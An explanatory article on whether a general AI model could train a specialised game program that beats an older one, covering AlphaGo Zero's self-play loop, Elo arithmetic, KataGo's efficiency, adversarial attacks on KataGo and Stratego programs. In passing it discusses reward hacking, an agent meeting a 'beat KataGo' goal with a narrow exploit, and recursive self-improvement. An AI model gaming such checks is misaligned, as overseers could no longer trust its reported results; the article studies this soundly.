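# Can a general AI model train a specialised system that beats an older one? Self-play, distillation, automated machine learning research and what they imply for self-improvement

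## What the question asks and what would count as a yes

A general AI model can play a game such as chess or Go by choosing each move itself, or it can write and run the software that trains another program to play. These are different abilities, since a mediocre Go player may be a good enough engineer to build a program that beats every professional. The question is whether a general model can do the same, and whether its program can beat an older one that specialists built for the game.

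A general model is an AI model trained for many tasks. The usual example is a large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text and can write code and operate software tools. A specialised system does one task or a narrow family of tasks. Examples are Stockfish, which only analyses and plays chess, and AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The predecessor is the older specialised system that the new one has to beat, and the term is useful only when the version is specified.

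Most modern game programs are built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. Training changes the weights until the outputs are good. The training pipeline is the code, data, learning method, settings and tests used to produce the trained system. To build one, somebody has to put the rules of the game into code, produce games to learn from, pick the size of the network, start the run, notice when it goes wrong and find the bug. A general model that only answers questions cannot do this, but an agent can. An agent is a general model that runs in a loop with tools, writing code, starting an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

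The last term is "verifier", which means a check on results that does not depend on the trained model's own assessment. In Go, the rules determine who won. In other tasks, the verifier may be a test set, which consists of questions with known answers that the developers kept out of the training data. If an agent reports that its new program is superhuman, that claim still has to be verified, for example by playing the program against its predecessor a hundred times.

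### Playing and training

General models have played games far worse than specialised systems. In August 2025, Google opened a public arena in which language models play each other at chess. Its announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, acknowledged that engines like Stockfish "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, while language models, as Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, rely on pattern recognition to reduce the number of moves they consider.

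A test with a fixed answer key gives a better idea of the gap. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. When it was released in December 2025, the best general model found fewer than 40% of the moves. Five human players each tried a sample of 20, which was somewhat harder than the full set, and the top two found 75%. Such figures go out of date quickly, and Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that by April 2026 the leading language model on one chess leaderboard had a rating of 1,869 on that leaderboard's own scale. But all these scores measure how well a model plays chess, and a model could get better at writing training code without getting any better at chess.

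A prediction market on chess draws the same line between what a model can do itself and what a system it builds can do. Users of the site Manifold are betting on the question *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, with a deadline of the end of 2028. The model may write out as much reasoning as it likes and run parallel copies of itself to compare moves, but it may not use chess engines or game databases. A clarification in December 2025 also ruled out any engine the model codes for itself, because the market's creator wants to know about the chess ability in the model's own weights. Coding an engine is close to training a specialised system, though an engine written by hand need not involve any training.

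A third way to get good moves out of a general model is to let it call an existing specialised system. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, expects the next generation of AI systems to work this way, for example by using AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, when they need the shape of a protein. A model that passes each position to Stockfish and repeats the answer would beat any human champion without playing the game itself or training anything.

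### What "beat" means in numbers

Chess and Go programmers measure strength in Elo, a rating scale for players on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is higher by d, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 rating points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64% of the available game points. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table instead of the formula, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* calls the formula a close approximation to the table. The table in the current regulations (FIDE, 2023) gives the same 64% for any lead from 99 to 106 rating points.

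The formula can also be reversed to turn a match result into a rating difference. A score of s corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)). This doesn't work when one player wins every game, because that player could be 800 points stronger or 3,000. FIDE calls the difference indeterminate in this case and uses 800 as a notional figure. Ratings are also relative to the pool of players that produced them, so a Go program's 5,000 can't be compared with a chess program's 2,700.

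### Four choices that change the answer

Whether the answer is yes depends on which predecessor the new system has to beat. DeepMind built several programs called AlphaGo, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports their ratings from one tournament played at five seconds per move.

| Program | Known for | Hardware in the tournament | Elo |
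|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learned from the rules alone | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

"The 2016 AlphaGo" and "the best Go program of today" are separate targets, and a yes for one is weak evidence of a yes for the other. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero are 1,446 Elo points apart. By the Elo formula, a new program rated halfway between them would be expected to win more than 98% of its games against AlphaGo Lee and lose to AlphaGo Zero by the same margin. Its makers could truthfully announce that they had beaten AlphaGo. Some builders are more precise about the opponent. For example, Eric Jang's *AutoGo*, a Go project in which the general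 model Claude ran the experiments, gives the exact release of the program it beat.

Match conditions matter as much. The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's neural network on its own, playing the move it gave the highest probability without looking ahead. It was rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the oldest version. The full program, which combines the same network with search, was rated 2,130 points higher and beats every earlier AlphaGo. Hardware also affects how a result should be read. An AlphaGo Zero trained for three days beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 using 4 TPUs against 48, which makes the win more impressive. A win would be less impressive if the new program needed ten times its opponent's hardware.

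The number of games also affects how precisely a match measures one program's lead over another. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, played two well-known chess matches against Stockfish. In the earlier one, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017), it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which is a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 Elo points. In the later match, Scientific American reported, it won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57% and a lead of about 52 points. If the games were independent, the first result is consistent with a true lead of roughly 68 to 134 points, and the second with one of 44 to 60. Those ranges do not overlap, so chance probably does not explain all of the difference, and the programs or the conditions must have differed as well. Anyone quoting AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish therefore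 has to specify the match.

The third choice is how much of the work the general model must do. The smallest contribution is writing code to someone else's design. A larger one is choosing the methods, and the largest is directing the research, which includes deciding what to try next and when to give up on an idea. Choices of method can matter a lot. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on a fixed set of games. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one added over 600 Elo, and merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. If a person picks the better design and the general model only writes the code for it, the model has contributed little of that gain of roughly 1,200 points.

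Finally, what did the general model start with? It might have had published papers, open code, or the games or weights of an existing strong system. Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) describes how earlier versions of AlphaGo began with thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, while AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules. Published papers are hard to withhold from a language model, since its training text very likely included them. Weights are easier to withhold, and a system's strength can depend heavily on them. Queen, a small language model released in October 2026 by three researchers at Princeton, explains its chess moves in words and plays at a rating of 2,697, around grandmaster level. It contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that this network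 alone rates 2,987. Without it, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen is therefore weaker than the network its makers put into it, which its own rating doesn't show.

### A scale for grading cases

Putting the four choices together gives a scale with four grades. A case earns the highest grade whose conditions it meets in full.

| Grade | What the general model did | What the result beat | What the model could start from |
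|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote code under direction; a person chose the method and the experiments | Nothing required beyond a working system | Anything |
| 2 | Chose experiments within a method that a person had set | A named older system, under stated conditions | Anything, including a strong system's games or weights |
| 3 | Chose the method as well and ran the project, with occasional correction from a person | A named older system, under stated conditions | Papers and open code, but no games, outputs or weights from a system already strong at the task |
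| 4 | Chose the goal's means alone; a person set the goal and nothing more | The current best system, with equal hardware and thinking time | As for Grade 3 |

AlphaGo Zero is not graded on this scale, because people did all the work. Suppose someone tells an agent to produce a chess program stronger than the Stockfish of 2017, and the agent downloads Leela's network, adjusts it slightly and wins the match. The agent gets Grade 2, even if nobody helped. The grade is meant to record whether the agent can train a strong system, and downloading one is little evidence of that, although it was sensible engineering.

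The scale is also crude because it ignores how strong the resulting system is. A project in which a person made every decision gets Grade 1 whether it beats the best program in the world or is a student exercise that barely works. A grade should therefore always come with the name of the opponent and the conditions of the match.

### Why forecasters care

Game-playing programs are convenient for forecasters of AI progress to watch because the results are easy to check. A Go match produces a score that is hard to fake, while much of what AI companies want from their models, such as good research judgement, has no score. In *Eric Jang*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Jang suggests using Go as the outer check on an automated researcher for this reason. Games would help show whether the agent was reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended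 task.

The task also resembles AI research on a small scale. Jang writes that his project is more about automating the researcher than mastering Go, and he gives several reasons for choosing the game. Training a Go network, like training a language model, means reducing prediction errors. Strong results in both fields come from fairly simple learning methods running on well-built distributed systems. Go data is easy to obtain because the program can generate its own games, and experiments run many orders of magnitude faster than physical experiments in robotics. He expects the skills to carry over to other kinds of AI research.

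Some people go further and argue that if a general model can do small-scale AI research, it may come to do it at full scale, which includes training general models. A model that helped train a better successor would leave the next round of research to that successor, which might then do the same. This is self-improvement through training, and some people take a yes on the game-playing task as an early sign of it. People were reading Go results this way before language models could code. Days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, related it to a long-running argument about whether an AI could improve itself very fast. Nearly a decade later, when Jang named biology and robotics as fields where an automated scientist might use what it had learned on Go, Dwarkesh added AI research itself and called that "the real crux".

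## How self-play produces a player stronger than its source

A general model that trains a Go program doesn't have to supply any good moves, because the training loop produces them. In self-play, a system learns from games against itself or copies of itself. Its first examples come from a player that moves at random, but after enough rounds it plays games that no human could match. AlphaGo Zero is the best-documented case.

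### The loop

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a Go position and gives two outputs. One is p, a list with a probability for each possible move. The other is v, a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network's weights, θ in the equations, start out random, so its first outputs are useless.

The program doesn't play straight from p. Before every move it runs a tree search, which looks at possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those and so on. Silver and colleagues used 1,600 simulations per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At each position s along the way, it takes the move a with the highest total of Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

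U(s,a) = c_puct × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that went through the move. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the network gave the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all legal moves b. The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. U is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the move's visits increase. The search therefore relies on the prior early on and on the average evaluations later.

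When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program adds the position and runs the network on it once. The resulting v then goes into the averages for every move on the path, with its sign flipped for the opponent's moves. After the last simulation, the visit counts become a new set of probabilities, π:

π_a ∝ N(s,a)^(1/τ)

The symbol τ is a temperature. It is 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, so the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which makes the games differ from each other. After that, the program always plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the prior at the current position with random noise, so that the search would sometimes try moves that the network gave almost no chance.

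At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position together with its π and a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the negative of a sum over moves, in which the search's probability for each move is multiplied by the logarithm of the network's probability for it. This term is smallest when p equals π. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. In it, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c is 0.0001.

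Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it was then used to generate games in place of the previous best. AlphaZero later dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

### A worked position

In an invented position, Black has only two moves worth considering, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. The first simulation through A returns a value of +0.2, but every later one reaches a strong reply by White and returns −0.6. Every simulation through B returns +0.4. In this example, c_puct is 1 and an untried move has a Q of 0.

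| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move followed | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, higher prior) | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.66 | B | +0.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | B | +0.4 |

By the third simulation, A's average has dropped to −0.2. Its exploration term is 0.7 × √2 / 3, or 0.33, for a total of 0.13. B has no evaluations yet, but its exploration term is 0.3 × √2, or 0.42, so the search tries it. After ten simulations A has 2 visits and B has 8, and with τ at 1 the new probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The search has reversed the network's ranking. The eleventh simulation would go back to A, because A's exploration term has kept growing.

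For this position, the second term of the loss is 1.03 with the network's old probabilities and would be 0.50 if the network matched the search exactly. Once training has moved the network closer to the search result, the next search of a similar position begins with B and can spend its simulations on the moves that follow. Jang told Dwarkesh that the network in effect absorbs the first thousand steps of search, so the next thousand start from a stronger player.

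The target for p does not depend on who wins. If Black blunders 50 moves later and loses, z is −1 and lowers v, but the network still learns to prefer B in this position.

### Why the copy is better than the original

AlphaGo Zero's network learns to copy π, which is its own first guess revised by a search of 1,600 simulations. If it copied the first guess itself, it would not improve. Silver and colleagues therefore call the search a "policy improvement operator", where a policy is any rule for choosing moves. The network also learns from the result of each game, which is determined by the rules and doesn't depend on the network's estimates. Without these results, a network that misjudged positions would steer the search towards bad moves and then train on them.

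Silver and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted human players' moves better than the self-taught network did, with 60.4% accuracy on its test set. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human games gave the second network a good start, but its training targets were no better than the moves people had played.

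Jang said in the interview with Dwarkesh that search can make a good policy worse if there are too few simulations or if the values at the end of each line are wrong. If the programs always resign early, for example, the training data contain few finished games, the network's judgement of late positions gets worse, and the errors spread back up the tree. Jang's remedy is to forbid resignation in about 10% of games. Silver and colleagues also forbade it in 10%, but their stated purpose was to check how often the program resigned games it could have won.

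At first, v is noise and gives the search little to work with, so most of the early learning is about which finished or nearly finished positions are wins. Jang found that about 50,000 random games on a 9×9 board were enough to teach a network to judge this fairly well, and that some of what it learned carried over to the full board.

### How much each game teaches

Many language models are now trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a whole task and learns from a single score at the end. Dwarkesh and Jang compared the two methods by counting bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

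In Dwarkesh's example, a model has to complete "The sky is". If the training data show that the next word is "blue", and the model gave "blue" a probability of q, it gains −log₂ q bits. If the model instead has to guess and receives only "right" or "wrong", it gains on average −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

| Chance that the guess is right | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from "right" or "wrong" |
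|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words is in the first row, where almost every guess is wrong and marking a guess wrong provides almost no information. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a similar ceiling of about 16 bits per token (a word or part of a word), which drops to about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is. An outcome score, by contrast, may come only after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

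Self-play avoids the worst of this in two ways. First, every game of Go has a winner, even between two random players, and a program playing its equal wins about half the time, which puts the result in the last row of the table. A beginner that trained only against a champion would lose every game and learn very little from the results. Second, and more importantly, search gives the network something to learn at every move. Jang imagines 100 games of 300 moves each between two equally good players, one of whom wins 51 to 49 because of a single clever move. A method that copies the winners' moves has one useful example among nearly 30,000 that change nothing. Search gives every one of those positions its own target, including the positions in lost games. Each target is a full set of probabilities, so the network also learns how good the second-best move was.

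None of this information is free, since each target costs 1,600 simulations.

The number of bits in a training signal can also be a misleading guide to how quickly a model improves. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, an essay from July 2026, reports that outcome-only training often improves language models within a few hundred steps and sometimes within ten. It explains that the few bits from outcome-only training all concern success at the task, while most of the bits from ordinary text prediction don't. The model must still succeed some of the time to begin with, according to the essay. The essay also groups AlphaZero with older game-playing systems that had to learn everything from sparse rewards. That description fits the first hours of AlphaZero's training, when search adds little, but it fits less well later, when most of the policy's training signal comes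 from the search.

### Where progress stops

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the loop in general terms in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). Write A for amplification, which here means running the network many times inside a search to get a stronger player. Write D for distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. The teacher is the current network with search, and the student is the next network without it. Each round replaces the network p with D(A(p)), where p now stands for the whole network, including its value estimates. Progress stops at a network p* for which

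p* = D(A(p*))

Such a network could be a perfect player, in which case the search finds no mistakes to correct. But the equation also holds if the search is too shallow to reveal the network's remaining mistakes, because A then returns the same moves it started with. It can also hold if the search finds better moves but the network is too small to learn them, because D then loses what A gained.

AlphaGo Zero seems closest to the last case. After 40 days of training, the program with search was still rated 2,130 Elo points above its network alone. Part of that gap arose because the program had five seconds a move in the tournament, against 0.4 in training, but search clearly still added a lot that the network had not learned. More simulations or a bigger network can move the stopping point. DeepMind's 40-day run used a network twice as deep as the one in its earlier three-day run.

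p* can also satisfy the equation yet be badly wrong about a position that neither copy ever steers towards, because D trains the network only on positions that come up in its own games.

### The matches

The three-day AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. For the match that ended 100–0, Silver and colleagues used the exact program that had played Lee Sedol in Seoul, under the same conditions and with two hours of thinking time. The 40-day version, after 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11 with the same time controls. That score corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points, close to the 327 in the five-second tournament.

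AlphaZero applied almost the same method to three games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train the networks. AlphaZero played 100-game matches at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drew | Lost | Training time to overtake a strong program |
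|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | Under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. "General" refers to the algorithm, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and so produced three specialised systems. The book also notes that AlphaZero slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero, but in that match it played the version trained for three days, and it never played the one trained for 40 days.

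In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, 25 with white and 3 with black, but many chess programmers thought Stockfish had played under a handicap. It ran on 64 threads with just one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which Tord Romstad, one of its original developers, said was far too little for so many threads. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time on critical moves, but the match allowed a fixed minute per move, which made this useless. The version used was also a year old. The hardware had no obvious way of being equalised, since AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million on ordinary processors.

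DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in the 1,000-game match it published a year later. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero still won clearly, but its Elo lead was about half as large as in the first match, so the critics were probably right that the first match overstated its advantage.

### What the method needs

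Self-play with search needs an exact simulator that takes very little compute to run. If an average game lasted 200 moves, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days ran about 1.6 trillion simulations. This is possible in Go because a computer can work out the position after any move almost instantly. A real-time video game such as StarCraft is harder to copy and rewind in the middle of play. Jang told Dwarkesh that the usual substitute is to hold one opponent fixed, train a new player by trial and error to beat it, and use that player as the teacher in place of search.

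A computer also has to be able to determine the winner. Human Go players stop when they agree on which stones are dead, but a program can't rely on such an agreement. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score any final board mechanically.

Finally, the search has to improve on the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero's selection rule returns to the same few moves many times and compares their averages. Jang pointed out that a language model sampling its next thought will almost never produce the same one twice, so there are no visit counts to compare. Self-play for language models therefore has to get its training signal in other ways.

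### Blind spots

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Jang told Dwarkesh that no human strategy seems able to beat the one AlphaGo found, but this is not true of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of it, could query its network during search, and learned only from their own side of the games.

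The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

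More search helped KataGo less than one might expect. The second adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. When KataGo ran ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

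A single Elo scale can't describe these results. A score of 97.3% would put the adversary some 620 points above KataGo, which is stronger than any professional. Yet ordinary amateurs, who would rank far below both, beat the adversary. This is a problem for any test that only checks whether a new system beats a named predecessor. An agent told to train a program that beats KataGo could produce one of these adversaries, which would win the match by a huge margin but can hardly play Go. Testing the new program against several different opponents, including weak ones, would expose this.

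KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired network at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. In one of their own, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

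| Defence | New attack | Adversary's wins | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same network | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| More such positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
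| Same network | Newly trained ring attack | 81% | 512 |

The newly trained adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the defended program's compute. The other defence used a different type of neural network, the vision transformer, in case the ordinary type had trouble recognising large rings, but it also lost to ring attacks. As of these experiments, no defence had held against a freshly trained adversary, though some had made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply. Wang and colleagues thought that far more training of this kind might eventually make the attacks require too much compute to find.

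With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. Two copies of a program share the same blind spot, so neither sets the trap and neither loses by falling into it. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but would take more computing. Simply adding unusual positions also has a drawback. Jang found that relabelling old positions with fresh searches worked as long as the current program could plausibly reach them, but positions it would never reach wasted the network's capacity.

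## Why older specialised systems become easier to beat

KataGo learned Go by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but with far less computing, and no general model helped to build it. People had been writing game programs that beat older ones for years before language models could write useful code. A general model that beats an old program may therefore only be matching the progress people were already making, which can be checked by measuring the rate of that progress.

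### Go, from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

Jang lists about 464,000 TPU-hours for training AlphaGo Zero and about 12,000 GPU-hours for training KataGo. Taken at face value, AlphaGo Zero used 39 times as much computing time. Both figures are about right, but each is for a single training run.

DeepMind did not report how many machines produced AlphaGo Zero's games, but *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, estimates the number from figures DeepMind did publish. For the three-day version, playing 4.9 million games in 72 hours, at 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 211 moves a game, would need 1,595 machines with 4 TPUs each. That comes to about 459,000 TPU-hours, or 464,000 including the 64 GPUs that updated the network. The same method gives about 5.4 million TPU-hours for the 40-day version, which played more games and used a deeper network.

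*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo's training run in June 2019 used about 27 V100s, a type of Nvidia GPU, for 19 days. That is 1.4 GPU-years, or roughly 12,000 GPU-hours. According to Wang and colleagues, the KataGo networks available in 2022 had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, or 360,000 GPU-hours.

Dividing 464,000 by 12,000 is still not a fair comparison, because a TPU and a V100 do different amounts of work in an hour. Wu has no figure for AlphaGo Zero and puts AlphaZero's Go run at 41 TPU-years, which can't be compared directly with V100 time either. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, is a better comparison because it trained on the same chip as KataGo. It used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, and KataGo overtook it with 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth as much.

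Wu also measured computation in a way that doesn't depend on the chip, by counting how often self-play ran the neural network and weighting each run by b × c², where b is the number of blocks of layers and c is the network's width in channels. By this measure too, KataGo used about 50 times less computation than ELF. It used about 10 times less than Leela Zero, which volunteers had been training for more than a year. In three matches of 400 games, KataGo won 60% to 64% against ELF. It never played AlphaGo Zero, so any comparison between those two is indirect.

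### Where KataGo's savings came from

KataGo played 4.2 million training games, nearly as many as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but each game took much less computation. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move. KataGo ran a full search on only a quarter of its moves, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later, and a quick search on the rest, with 100 at first and 200 later. It therefore averaged 225 simulations a move, rising to 400.

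This scheme eases a conflict between the network's two outputs. The value output learns from the result of each game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output needs deep searches, because the result of a shallow search rarely differs from the network's first guess. KataGo used quick searches to finish games sooner and trained only on the positions it had searched fully. It also started with a small network that, by Wu's measure, needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation to run as the final one, and switched to full size only after seven and a half days.

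Wu measured what each technique contributed by removing one at a time from training runs of about two days. The last column shows how many times longer training took to reach the same strength without that technique.

| Technique | What it does | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will own each point on the board, and the final margin | 1.65× |
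| Global pooling | Layers that see only nearby points also receive averages and maximums over the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The network receives facts about captures and safe areas, and finished games end sooner | 1.55× |
| Varying the search size | Full searches on some moves, quick ones on the rest | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | The network has one more thing to learn from each position | 1.30× |
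| Forced trials of unlikely moves | The search tries them, and the training targets leave out those that turn out badly | 1.25× |

The ownership targets probably help so much because a lost game alone doesn't show where on the board things went wrong. A map of which player ended up owning each point directs the correction to the area the network misjudged.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. Ordinary debugging can save a lot of training time. *Updates and a New Run*, on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that the June run surpassed an earlier one-week run in just over three days on slightly less hardware. The changes were major bug fixes and minor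 optimisations.

### QZero: Go without search

KataGo made search cheaper, and a more recent project left it out of training altogether. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero on a single machine with seven GPUs for five months. Its network estimates a value Q(s,a) for every legal move a in a position s. After each move in self-play, training pulls that estimate towards

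r − V(s′)

Here r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and V(s′) is the network's estimate of how good the next position s′ is for the opponent, plus a small bonus for keeping several moves in play. A random network produces meaningless targets, and in three attempts to start with one, the outputs collapsed to identical values. Liu and Wang then trained first on the final results of games, and all three new attempts worked.

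The QZero paper describes the system's level as comparable to AlphaGo's, which is true only of AlphaGo's network playing without search. QZero reached 5-dan on an online Go platform, which the paper converts to an Elo of 2,000 to 2,100. AlphaGo's network alone had an Elo of about 2,200, and the full program that beat Lee Sedol had 3,739. QZero also played without search, and adding it would probably help a great deal, but the paper didn't test that.

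QZero trained on seven GPUs for five months, or about 25,000 GPU-hours. That is twice KataGo's total, although QZero's gaming cards were slower than V100s. The result is better evidence that two people can train a good amateur-level player by a new method on hardware that fits in one machine than that seven GPUs are now enough to reach AlphaGo's match strength.

### Stratego, from DeepNash to Ataraxos

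Costs have fallen more steeply in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and identifies the opponent's pieces mostly by fighting them. A player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play without search. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the site Gravon and reached third place, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022). Three years later a university team built Ataraxos, which *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) compares with DeepNash in detail. *Nature* published the Ataraxos work on 30 September 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

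| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |
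| Authors of the paper | 34 | 6 |

DeepNash's training time is from the memory of one of its developers, so its cost is approximate.

Ataraxos also played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had beaten DeepNash in 2023. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. That is a score of 85%, or a lead of about 300 Elo points. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

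Hidden information makes self-play unstable. As in rock-paper-scissors, each new strategy can beat the last one without being better overall. DeepNash and Ataraxos discourage this by penalising the network for moving too far from a reference strategy. In Ataraxos, the penalty and the size of each training step start large and shrink together, so that learning is fast early on and settles later. Ataraxos also trains only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and the final player stronger. During a game, it estimates what the hidden pieces are, plays out candidate moves and adjusts its choice. This search added 123 Elo points, so most of its strength came from the trained network.

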